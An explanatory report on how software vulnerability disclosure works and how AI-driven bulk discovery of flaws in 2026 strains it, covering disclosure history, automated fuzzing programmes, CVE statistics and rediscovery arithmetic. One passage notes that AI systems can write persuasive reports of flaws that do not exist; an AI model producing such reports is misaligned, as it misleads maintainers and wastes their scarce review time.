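# Publishing attack methods that AI systems generate in bulk

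## How security flaws are disclosed, and how AI has changed the supply

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about security flaws in software, usually starting with the people who can fix them and telling everyone else later. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or design that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do, such as read another user's files. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability for an attacker's purposes. Publishing the details of a flaw helps people protect their machines but also helps attackers build exploits, so security researchers have argued for decades about who should learn what, and when. Most settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. They reached that compromise when a fairly small number of skilled people found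 flaws, a few at a time. AI systems now find flaws and write exploits by the thousand, and it is unclear how much of the practice will survive.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher is testing a free software library that reads image files. The library reserves memory based on the width stated in each file, without checking it. A file with a false width makes the library write past the end of the reserved memory, where an attacker may be able to plant instructions. The researcher builds a tiny image that crashes the library every time. This image is a reproducer, or proof of concept, which is an input that shows the flaw is real, whether or not it does harm. An exploit would be an image that lets an attacker silently take over the phone of anyone who opens it, and turning a crash into an exploit takes more work.

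The researcher writes privately to the library's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, who is often an unpaid volunteer. The maintainer first triages the report, checking whether it is real and how serious it is compared with everything else in the queue, then writes a fix and tests that it breaks nothing. During this period, called the embargo, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. Our library is also part of a web browser and two brands of phone. If one maker publishes early, the others' customers are exposed, so all of them have to agree on a date.

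A researcher who gets no answer, or who faces too many vendors to contact, can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Its staff try to reach the vendor, help develop and test patches, and notify other companies that ship the same code. CERT/CC typically plans to publish 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor.

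On the agreed day, the maintainer releases the corrected version and an advisory listing the affected versions and the remedy. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record appears at about the same time. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations give each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many of these organisations are software vendors that issue records for their own products. The CVE catalogue is the closest thing to a public count of known flaws, though it omits those that people find but never disclose.

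The phones remain vulnerable until their makers build the new library into an update and the owners install it. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maintainer repaired.

### The quarrel over publication

In the early years researchers mostly told the vendor and waited. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, vendors ignored them, and some threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". So researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing all the details without waiting for a fix, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Schneier says software companies started fixing flaws only after that.

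CERT/CC took a middle course. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (October 2000), Shawn Hernan told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish every vulnerability it received 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed. It could move the date if, for instance, attacks had already begun or a fix required changing an established standard. The centre would continue to withhold exploit code, the magazine Government Technology reported. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period.

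Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the vendors' case a year later. In the preceding months, a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had caused what Culp estimated to be billions of dollars in damage. Culp (2001) wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that every one of them used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code and even its file names. He argued that researchers should inform the vendor, wait for the patch and then tell users which products were affected and what an attacker could do. They should leave out instructions for exploiting the flaw, since an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works.

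Against this kind of argument, Schneier said that a flaw harms the vendor's customers far more than the vendor, so a company will pay to fix a secret flaw only if someone can embarrass it by making the flaw public. He thought private reporting with a head start for the vendor was a good idea, but that it worked only because vendors still faced the threat of full disclosure. Secrecy could also work only if attackers could not find flaws for themselves, and they plainly could. The security engineer Marcus Ranum, a third kind of sceptic, regarded disclosure as a marketing ploy that had mainly created a grey market in exploits, according to a Bugtraq post of January 2007, *seeking comments on disclosure articles*.

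The worms are good evidence that published exploit code makes attacks easier. They are weaker evidence for not publishing, because Culp also reported that vendors had released patches for these flaws as much as a year in advance and that few people had installed them. Publication can push vendors to write fixes, but it did much less to get users to install them, and that problem has lasted longer than the dispute over disclosure.

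In 2011, Schneier's *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure* described an "uneasy truce" between researchers and vendors that seemed to be breaking down. Fixed deadlines replaced it, at least for the large vendors. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, began work in 2014 and gave every vendor 90 days to fix each flaw. Before that, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) called the results not "particularly compelling" because many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

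The rule caused friction early on. Google published one Microsoft flaw two days before a patch was due, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, and in February 2015 it introduced an extension of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix already on the way. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 85% of the 154 bugs they had fixed, and for 95% of the 73 that were both filed and fixed since the previous October. The second figure somewhat overstates the policy's success because it excludes bugs filed since October that were still open in February. Later figures are stronger evidence. Tim Willis (2020) of Project Zero reported that 97.7% of bugs were fixed under deadline in 2019, and by July 2025 Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years. These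 are Google's own figures, and they mostly concern vendors with paid security staff, but the comparison with Google's earlier decade without deadlines supports Schneier's view of what makes companies act.

Project Zero has kept adjusting the rule since. From 2021, if a vendor fixed a flaw on time, it held back technical details for 30 days after the fix so that users had time to install it. In a 2025 trial, it began to announce which vendor it had reported a flaw to within a week of the report, without describing the flaw. Other finders' deadlines came under pressure in 2026, when the number of reports jumped.

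### A good order of events

Deadlines, embargoes and advisories are attempts to make certain events happen before others. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, CERT/CC researchers Householder and Spring (2022) judge how well disclosure works by the order in which six events occur. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines each event.

| Event | In the case of the image library |
|---|---|
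| V, vendor aware | The maintainer learns of the flaw |
| F, fix ready | A corrected version exists, released or not |
| D, fix deployed | Users are running the corrected version |
| P, public aware | An advisory, a talk or a news story reveals the flaw |
| X, exploit public | Someone posts a method of attack that others can reproduce |
| A, attacks observed | Someone catches the flaw in use against a victim |

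An exploit that its author keeps private does not count as X, because outsiders cannot see it.

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but most of these are impossible. The vendor has to know of a flaw before fixing it, and the fix has to be ready before anyone can install it. News that reaches the public also reaches the vendor, and a published exploit makes the flaw public. These rules leave 70 orders. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* compares them using twelve preferences about pairs of events, such as that the vendor should know before the public does and that the fix should be ready before attacks begin. The best order, V F D P X A, satisfies all twelve. The worst, A X P V F D, satisfies none, and in it the maintainer of our library first hears of the flaw after attackers have used it and someone has posted exploit code.

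CERT/CC prefers that a public exploit come before attacks, because attackers have a greater advantage when they use a method that defenders have never seen. It says this is not an argument for releasing exploits.

Suppose that at each step, every event the rules allow is equally likely to come next. The worst order then occurs once in 12 cases, and the best once in 384. The best order requires the right event to come next out of four possibilities three times in a row, then out of three, then out of two (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 384). Coordinated disclosure has to do better than chance. It seldom achieves the best order for software that people install themselves, because they have to hear about an update before they can apply it. A company that runs the software on its own servers can fix it before anyone outside knows about the flaw.

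The scheme records the order of events but not the time between them, so an exploit that appears an hour after the fix scores the same as one that appears a year later. This limit matters a good deal once machines do the work. A fix also spreads gradually from machine to machine, so "fix deployed" is not really a single moment, as CERT/CC acknowledges.

### What the practice takes for granted

Among other things, coordinated disclosure makes sense only if flaws are scarce, or at least hard to find. Repairing one of ten serious flaws in a program is progress, but if there are ten thousand that anyone can find, an attacker can just use another. Researchers never settled which is the case. One early study found no clear sign that mature software runs out of flaws, while another found that flaws in the OpenBSD operating system declined after years of audits. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) takes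 the extreme position that the supply is mathematically infinite, but concedes that ease of discovery is what matters in practice. It also puts the share of vulnerabilities that are ever exploited below 6%.

The practice also assumes that two people seldom find the same flaw, because an embargo protects users only while no one but the finder and the vendor knows about it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* a much-cited estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws a year. Project Zero's staff already doubted that rediscovery was rare, and gave the overlap between the flaws they found and those attackers found as a reason for deadlines.

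The ninety-day disclosure deadline is also based on how fast people work. It suits a vendor whose engineers receive a manageable number of reports, read them, and ship a patch in a regular update, but it wasn't designed for a volunteer with several hundred reports.

Turning a flaw into an attack also has to be slow or expensive. Project Zero relied on this when it defended occasionally publishing unpatched flaws. It argued that its reports usually described one link in a chain of several, and that an attacker able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. Older data also support the claim. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. Half of those exploits were out within two days, so delay gave users little protection. Users were safe mostly because nobody bothered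 to write exploits for the other 96%, which is less reassuring as exploits become cheaper to write.

### The supply in 2026

Warnings that AI would upset this arrangement came before there was much to measure. In an abstract that Schneier (2026) reposted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the cyber policy specialist Melissa Hathaway argued that AI was changing the balance between finding flaws and repairing them, and called for urgent investment in repair. The best measurements so far come from a survey, or "systematization of knowledge" (SoK), that Lbath and colleagues published in November 2026. Their team was led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

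For the first half of the survey, the team used AI agents to collect and read reports of what AI systems had done on real software, from a corpus of 53,057 sources. The agents graded each result on a six-level scale of autonomy borrowed from self-driving cars, running from no contribution to a system that picks its own targets. Two of the authors then checked the grades and at first agreed with the agents on only 10 of the 16 most recent ratings. They spelled out their rules, had the agents grade everything again, and agreed on the top level in 15 of 16. The team concludes that by October 2025, AI systems could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in a given piece of real software with no human help. By April 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also find and confirm vulnerabilities this way, about ten months after the first system to do so.

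For the second half, the team gathered 503 statements by AI companies, software vendors, maintainers, agencies and researchers about how AI would affect security, and checked them against public records. The main source was the CVE catalogue as it stood on 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records since 2018. The team also used advisories with known report and fix dates, public collections of exploit code, and the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used.

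The catalogue gained 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Monthly additions rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October and were still climbing. Additions rose in every class of vulnerability and from about two thirds of the largest issuers of records.

AI's share of this increase is harder to determine. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. These records make up 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's total and account for about 2,000 of the 50,000 additional records. Lbath and colleagues rightly treat this count as a lower bound, because most records do not list any tool and researchers do not have to disclose that they used AI. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) produced two thirds of the overall increase, so a change in how a few organisations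 issue records could change the total considerably.

The identity of these issuers points towards AI. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of 1.6. Vendors always had their own source code, but something in 2026 made searching it much more productive, and AI systems that read code are the obvious candidate. The true AI share is unlikely to be close to 3%, but the records don't contain enough information for a better estimate.

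The share of records rated "critical" or "high", the top two grades of severity, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. The share also rose when the comparison is limited to the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Part of the rise continues an older trend, because the share among the issuers of 2025 had been going up by about four points a year since 2023. Records that credit an AI system are rated no more severe than others from the same issuers.

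Severe bugs at least ten years old also surfaced 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, counting only bugs whose faulty code the team could date. The team could date most of the Linux kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of the rest, so this finding applies more to the kernel than to software in general. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI systems have swept through existing code, but the code with known dates shows no sign of that yet.

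The people who find flaws have changed as well. The records for January to October 2026 credit 10,326 distinct finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Finders with no credit in any earlier record received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, after years in which their share had fallen. Fewer than half of the records name a finder, and the team counted names, so an experienced finder using a new alias counts as new. Even so, a reversal this large suggests that finding a publishable flaw no longer takes long training. It also means that many reports now come from people whom maintainers have never dealt with and whose judgement they have no reason to trust.

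Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the typical time from report to fix under coordinated disclosure, or in the typical time from disclosure to attack.

A single AI company can now account for much of the supply. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that six weeks later Anthropic counted 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, including 6,202 that were rated, or seemed likely to be rated, high or critical. Project Zero, whose 90-day disclosure deadline became the model for much of the industry, took eleven years to file about 2,100 reports. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Project Zero's covers finished reports and analysis of Anthropic's findings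 was still under way.

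## What earlier automated bug-finding programmes did with their findings

Automated tools were finding software flaws in bulk long before language models could read code. Most used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly damaged inputs and noting which ones make it crash. The people who ran these tools soon had too many findings to handle in the usual way, by writing to each vendor and agreeing on a disclosure date, so they tried quite different rules. One researcher refused to hand over any flaws, and Google still runs two large programmes with opposite policies on secrecy.

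### Teaching vendors the method

In March 2010 the security researcher Charlie Miller described an experiment with a very crude fuzzer. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Run its the fuzz* (2010), a short script changed one randomly chosen bit of a PDF or PowerPoint file and opened the result in Adobe Reader, Apple's Preview, Microsoft PowerPoint or OpenOffice. Miller then checked which crashes an attacker could exploit. He found 20 exploitable flaws in Preview and three or four in each of the other programs. iTnews' *20 zero-day flaws in Apple's OS X to be revealed at conference* puts the total at about 30. Miller wanted to show what anyone could expect from simple fuzzing, since most talks on the subject presented either a clever new tool or a single impressive bug.

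Miller wouldn't tell the vendors what the flaws were, but offered to show them how to find the bugs themselves. "We find a bug, they patch it," Miller told ITBusiness.ca, adding that repeating this did not make the product more secure. Keizer (2010), in *Pwn2Own winner tells Apple, Microsoft to find their own bugs*, reports that Miller had expected the crude fuzzer to find nothing and was disappointed by how little skill it took to find the bugs.

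A good argument for Miller's choice not to report the flaws is that a vendor that learns to fuzz its own code will also find the ones the outside researcher missed, and can keep finding new ones as the code changes. The jump in vendors' CVE records for their own products in 2026 fits this argument. But customers stayed exposed in the meantime, and an attacker who heard about the method could repeat it as easily as Apple could. Without reports, Miller also had no way to hold vendors to a deadline, so there is no repair rate to compare with those of later programmes.

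### Writing to strangers

CERT/CC tried to notify the developer of every Android app that failed its automated test for a flaw in encrypted connections. When a phone app opens an encrypted connection, it should check the server's certificate, which proves that the server is the real one. If the app skips this check, somebody on the same Wi-Fi network can pose as a bank and collect passwords. In 2014 Will Dormann of CERT/CC released Tapioca, a tool that sits between an app and its server and records whether the app accepts a false certificate. Dormann used it to test Android apps automatically, many at a time.

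CERT/CC tested apps while they ran, because scanning the code alone would have produced many false alarms about code that looks faulty but never runs. Its reports were better than many that maintainers get from people. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, each app's author received a log of the intercepted traffic, a list of the addresses the app had contacted and guidance on the repair.

The centre also listed the affected apps in a public spreadsheet. In September 2014, when the list held close to 350 apps, Dormann told Threatpost that it would grow as testing continued and that CERT/CC was also notifying the apps' developers. The centre seems to have dropped its usual 45-day wait. CERT/CC's *Multiple Android applications fail to properly validate SSL certificates* (2014) advised users to avoid the affected apps and untrusted networks, and pointed out that a bank's website usually offers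 the same services as its app. That advice is a good reason for publishing early, because users could act on the list at once, whereas with many flaws they can do nothing until a fix arrives.

By January 2015 the centre had tested a million free apps and found 23,667 that failed, about 2.4%. SC Magazine's *RSA 2015 thousands of Android apps found to be vulnerable* (2015) reports that only 6% of the authors it notified responded, and that most of those either didn't understand the problem or weren't worried by it. Some considered the messages harassment, according to Threatpost, and just 0.1% wrote back with details of a fix. Dormann compared the exercise to "cold calls". SC Magazine gives the number of repaired apps as 1,000 out of 24,000, which cannot be right, because 0.1% of 24,000 is 24. The magazine probably took 0.1% of the million apps tested instead. Some authors may have repaired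 their apps without saying so, so the true number is likely to be higher than 24, though nobody knows by how much.

Dormann said that CERT/CC had forwarded 10,000 cases, and that MITRE, which assigns CVE identifiers, asked the centre to stop because it was finding too many. As a result, apps with millions of users had a known flaw but no CVE record. An earlier CERT/CC tool had produced 73 distinct crashes in ActiveX controls, small programs that run inside other Windows software, and the vendor replied that 73 was too many to handle.

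App stores were in a stronger position than CERT/CC because a developer who ignores a research centre may still answer the company that distributes the app. In August 2014, CERT/CC wrote to Google and Amazon and suggested that they run similar tests before accepting an app. By April 2015, Google was warning some developers, and its store policy allowed it to remove vulnerable apps.

Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, ran into a similar problem with Java and also tried to do the repairs. Many Java projects downloaded components over unencrypted connections, so an attacker on the network could replace a component with a malicious one. The companies behind Maven Central and three other large component repositories agreed to stop serving such connections around 15 January 2020. Despite their warning, a fifth of Maven Central's downloads were still unencrypted that month, down from a quarter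 in June 2019, according to Leitschuh and Way in *Scaling the Security Researcher to Eliminate OSS Vulnerabilities Once and For All*. Cutting off unencrypted connections protected the projects that used these repositories, even if their maintainers had paid no attention to the warning.

That left projects that relied on smaller repositories. Leitschuh had written a query in CodeQL, a language for searching source code for patterns, and GitHub could run it across the open-source projects it hosts. Leitschuh then built a bot that opened a pull request on each affected project, which is a public proposal to change the code that a maintainer can accept with a click. Each pull request therefore revealed the flaw and its fix together, with no embargo or deadline.

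Maintainers merged about 40% of the 1,596 pull requests in this campaign. (GitHub Security Lab puts the number of requests above 1,700.) Leitschuh's next two bulk campaigns had much lower merge rates. One corrected a weak random number generator in applications built with JHipster, a tool that generates the starting code for a website. Maintainers merged 2.3% of its 3,467 requests. The other repaired a memory overflow, and maintainers merged 7.6% of its 1,885 requests. Across the three campaigns, they merged roughly 12%.

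These results are a reason to doubt that large numbers of machine-written patches will solve the problem of machine-found flaws. Leitschuh's repairs were small and ready to use, but most were never merged. The merge rates probably understate how often active maintainers accepted the repairs, because JHipster's starting code also ends up in abandoned trial projects. Even so, a finder who searches all public code will reach many such projects, and a public pull request shows attackers which ones are still vulnerable.

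When Leitschuh privately reported a related flaw in Amazon's software kit for Java programmers, Amazon offered a bounty if Leitschuh signed a non-disclosure agreement, but declined to show the agreement in advance. Bulk pull requests also caused problems with GitHub. Leitschuh's bot kept hitting the site's limits on automated activity, and Leitschuh's profile page showed an error for most of 2020. Leitschuh and Way advise others to contact GitHub before starting and to sign every change, so that maintainers know where the code came from and that they may legally use it.

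### Two programmes, one private and one public

Projects join Google's OSS-Fuzz by choice, so their developers don't receive unsolicited bug reports. The developers write small functions, called fuzz targets, that pass arbitrary data to the part of the program they want to test. Google's machines continually rebuild the project and run the fuzzer on these functions. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, alters one at random and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the fuzzer has found a bug. If the altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and later alters it again, which helps it reach deeper into the program.

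The system does much of the triage before a person sees the bug. It discards duplicates, minimises the crashing input and identifies the range of code changes that introduced the bug. After a developer attempts a fix, it tests whether the crash still occurs.

At first only the project's members can read the report. It becomes public 90 days after discovery or 30 days after a fix, whichever comes first, and a bot posts a warning as the deadline approaches. Because these deadlines are fixed, nobody has to negotiate a date for each bug, which would hardly be possible with thousands of them.

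*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) collected 23,907 public bug reports from 316 projects, dated May 2016 to October 2020. Developers fixed 16,952 of these bugs, or 71%, within 90 days. The study gives 90% because it counts only the 18,759 bugs with a confirmed fix and excludes the other 5,148. The 71% figure is a better measure of how often developers met the 90-day deadline. It is still slightly too high, because fixed bugs usually become public sooner than unfixed ones and are therefore overrepresented in the last few months of the sample.

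Developers were much more likely to fix bugs they could reliably reproduce. Ding and Le Goues class 3,139 of the bugs as "flaky", meaning the crashing input doesn't crash the program every time. Developers left 86% of these unfixed, compared with 12% of the rest. Some flaky bugs may not be real faults, for instance when a test machine was briefly overloaded, and few developers want to write a patch for a fault they can't reproduce.

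When developers did fix a bug, they did so quickly, in a median of 5.3 days overall and 2.8 days for overflows like the one in the image library. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller et al., 2023) examined 44,102 OSS-Fuzz issues and found a median of two days between detection and repair.

The form of the report and the developers' decision to take part are more likely explanations for this speed than fresh memories of the code. Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz typically caught a bug within five days of its introduction, but Keller and colleagues traced bugs through the projects' code histories and found a median lifespan of 324 days. The two studies seem to date a bug's introduction differently. Keller and colleagues also found that the developer who introduced a bug was the one who fixed it in fewer than half of the cases where they could tell, so developers evidently fix old bugs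 in other people's code quickly too. The developers' decision to take part also limits what we can conclude from the 71%, because a project whose developers write fuzz targets is already better run than most.

Even willing projects had trouble with volume. In many larger projects, bugs were found slowly for long stretches and then in bursts, and Ding and Le Goues warn that a burst can overwhelm developers and make them defensive. Developers also followed their own priorities. When a bug crashes a program so often that the fuzzer cannot get past it, OSS-Fuzz labels it a blocker and includes a request to fix it, but developers took a median of 12 days to fix blockers and 4 days to fix other bugs.

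Few of these findings reached the public catalogue. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 OSS-Fuzz bugs to CVE records, even though the programme had found thousands of severe memory errors. If maintainers now request records for AI-found flaws that they would once have fixed without one, the 2026 surge in records is larger than the increase in discovery. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could hardly explain a doubling of records in a single year.

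Google applies nearly the opposite rule to bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its kernel fuzzer, Syzkaller, generates small programs that send the kernel up to ten requests each. When one of them triggers a fault, a service called syzbot posts the crash report on a public website, where developers discuss it and propose fixes, according to *KGym* (2024). Attackers can read about the bug as soon as maintainers can, usually before anyone has started on a patch. But anyone can run Syzkaller, so attackers could find many of the same crashes themselves, and an embargo would protect users less than it would if the tool were private.

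Lbath and colleagues found that kernel developers fixed 2,168 of 8,387 syzbot reports from 2019 to 2023 within 90 days, or 26%. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) reports just over 5,570 syzbot bugs in six years, fewer than Lbath and colleagues count in five, probably because the larger number includes reports that developers closed as invalid. If so, 26% is too low, but dividing by the smaller number gives only about 39%, still far below OSS-Fuzz's 71%.

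Most syzbot bugs are eventually fixed. Bursey and colleagues report patches for 4,604 of them, about 83%, and by November 2025 the site listed more than 6,500 fixed and 1,500 open bugs in Linux, according to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025). *From Finding to Deployment* (2026) followed 6,946 fixed bugs from first crash to patch and found that developers quickly closed those whose crash reports pointed clearly to a cause. They took longer to fix hangs and use-after-free errors, in which the kernel keeps using memory that it has already released. The delay in fixing use-after-free errors is worrying because attackers can often use them to take control of the machine, and anyone can read about the errors before they are fixed.

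Comparing the two programmes gives decent evidence that publishing at once doesn't guarantee a quick repair, but only weak evidence about how much secrecy helps. Private reports and deadlines could explain the gap between them, since a deadline puts pressure on developers through the threat of publication, and that threat is gone once syzbot has published a bug. This would fit Schneier's account of why vendors act. But kernel code is unusually difficult, its developers did not sign up project by project, and the two programmes find different kinds of bugs. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing differences between programmes to how they send reports, and none of these programmes assigned its bugs at random to different disclosure rules.

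### From crashes to exploits

All these rules were more tolerable because a fuzzer's output is far from a finished attack. About 52% of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues's sample mainly make a program crash or run out of resources. Another 14% can leak data from memory, and 2% are overflows that write to it. So when OSS-Fuzz published an unfixed bug after 90 days, or syzbot published a new one, attackers got a useful starting point but still had most of the skilled work to do. The unfixed bugs in that sample had been open for a median of 437 days, a delay that would have been much more dangerous if each bug had come with an exploit.

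That protection is now much weaker. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, close to the 14% achieved by Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. An attacker could give such a model a public list of open kernel bugs, with reproducers, and have it try to exploit each one. Most attempts would fail, but the attacker would lose little by trying. Publishing unpatched bugs immediately is therefore harder to defend than it was when syzbot began, even if attackers can still get around any secrecy by running Syzkaller themselves.

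Fuzzer reports are also easy to check, because each contains an input that the maintainer can run to see the program crash. AI systems have brought back the problem of reports that are slow to check, since they can write a persuasive account of a flaw that doesn't exist, and somebody has to read the whole thing to find out. OSS-Fuzz's fast repairs depended on easy checking, so they are a poor guide to how maintainers will handle reports that consist mainly of argument.

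The record of unsolicited reports is a better guide, because the response to a report depends more on who receives it than on how the flaw was found. App authors ignored a respected institution that sent them evidence and instructions. Maintainers of most Java projects ignored finished patches. App stores and component repositories could act for thousands of projects at once, and developers who had asked for reports mostly fixed the flaws. An AI system that finds more flaws or writes better patches does little by itself to provide a maintainer who will act on them.

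The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2025, largely avoided this difficulty by planting flaws in real open-source projects for automated systems to find and patch. Planted flaws put no users at risk and need no disclosure, and for the same reason Lbath and colleagues count results on them as benchmark scores. The systems also found genuine flaws, which had to be reported to the projects' maintainers. FuzzingBrain's developers, one of the finalist teams, reported selectively. By February 2026 they had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had fixed 36. That is a far higher fix rate than Leitschuh's bulk campaigns achieved, but on a much smaller scale, with an average of between two and three reports per project compared with about 76 for OSS-Fuzz.

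## Rediscovery, and whether keeping a flaw secret still protects users

How long an embargo protects users depends on the rediscovery rate, which is how quickly other people find a flaw that someone is keeping secret. Researchers have tried to estimate this rate for about twenty years, and most of their figures come from a time when only specialists searched for flaws.

### The arithmetic of an embargo

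In the simplest model, a secret flaw has the same small chance of being rediscovered each day, however long it has been secret. If other people find it at rate r per day, the chance that at least one does so within T days is 1 − exp(−rT). When rT is small, this is close to rT, so halving the embargo roughly halves the risk.

A much-cited estimate from RAND, an American research institute, is that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. It comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied more than 200 exploits that a group of professional exploit developers had collected between 2002 and 2016. Over half of the exploits used flaws that were still publicly unknown. In the model, the annual rate means a 1.4% chance over 90 days for each flaw. A researcher with one flaw can ignore a risk that small, but a company holding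 5,000 should expect outsiders to find about 70 of them in that time, and it can't tell in advance which ones.

Now suppose, for illustration, that each flaw has a 20% chance of rediscovery every month, a rate nobody has measured. The chance over 90 days rises to about 49%, and the company should expect outsiders to find about 2,400 of its flaws.

The date of a rediscovery also affects how long users are exposed. An attacker who finds the flaw on day 80 of a 90-day embargo has 10 days to use it before the fix, and one who finds it on day 5 has 85. For an embargo of T days and a constant rediscovery rate of r per day, the average exposure is T − (1 − exp(−rT))/r days.

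| Rediscovery rate | Chance within 7 days | Chance within 90 days | Average exposure in a 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.1% | 1.4% | Under 1 day |
| 20% a month | 5% | 49% | 24 days |
| 50% a day | 99% | Almost 100% | 89 days |

The estimates in the last column are pessimistic because they count everyone who finds the flaw as an attacker. If only one in ten finders is an attacker, the 24 days fall to about three.

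These figures also give a rough test of when immediate publication is better. Publication exposes users from the first day until the fix, so at a rediscovery rate of 20% a month, it is better only if the publicity brings a fix in less than 24 days instead of 90. At 5.7% a year, the fix would have to arrive within hours. Even a high rediscovery rate therefore doesn't make secrecy pointless by itself. If 49% of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days, about half still stay secret for the whole period, while publication would have revealed all of them. The case for openness is strong when other people find the flaw within days, or when secrecy slows the fix.

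### Estimates from before the surge

RAND's own numbers don't fit the constant-rate model very well. CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* reports that outsiders had disclosed 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days and 40% after 14 years, whereas a steady 5.7% a year would give 1.4% and 56%. But Ablon and Bogart also estimated that the average exploit lasts 6.9 years before somebody else discloses its flaw, which implies a higher rate of about 14% a year, or 3.5% over 90 days. Part of the gap may come from the samples. The 6.9-year average covers 127 exploits with a known date of discovery and leaves out those the researchers classed as "immortal", which makes it shorter. A 90-day risk of between 1% and 4% seems reasonable for flaws of this kind.

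A more serious problem is that RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. Ablon told CyberScoop that a hostile government might have found the same flaws and kept quiet, which the data would not show. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that the collection is small and may be unusual. The true rate was probably higher than 5.7%, but nobody can work out from these records how much higher.

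In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched 2,679 records of mostly serious vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for flaws that at least two parties had reported separately. They found such duplicates for 12.7% of the records.

| Software | Records | With a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
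| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

An earlier version of the study gave higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then found that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's fuzzing system reporting the same bug twice, or from one person sending several reports. They checked the Chrome records by hand and lowered the estimate. The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in that library, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records name only one of them, so the study doesn't count it as a rediscovery.

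The 12.7% and 5.7% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the risk was about double RAND's estimate. RAND's 5.7% is a yearly rate, while 12.7% is the share of flaws that were reported twice at any time. Most of the repeat reports came early, with more than 60% of Chrome's arriving within a month of the first report. About 6.5% of all Chrome flaws were therefore reported again within a month, more than ten times RAND's monthly rate.

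Much of this difference comes from the kinds of flaws in each source. Professional exploit developers want flaws that will stay secret, so their collections probably contain few that are easy to find, while a browser's bug tracker contains whatever people report. The tracker is the better guide for embargoes because they cover the flaws that people report to vendors. It also leaves out flaws that people find but don't report.

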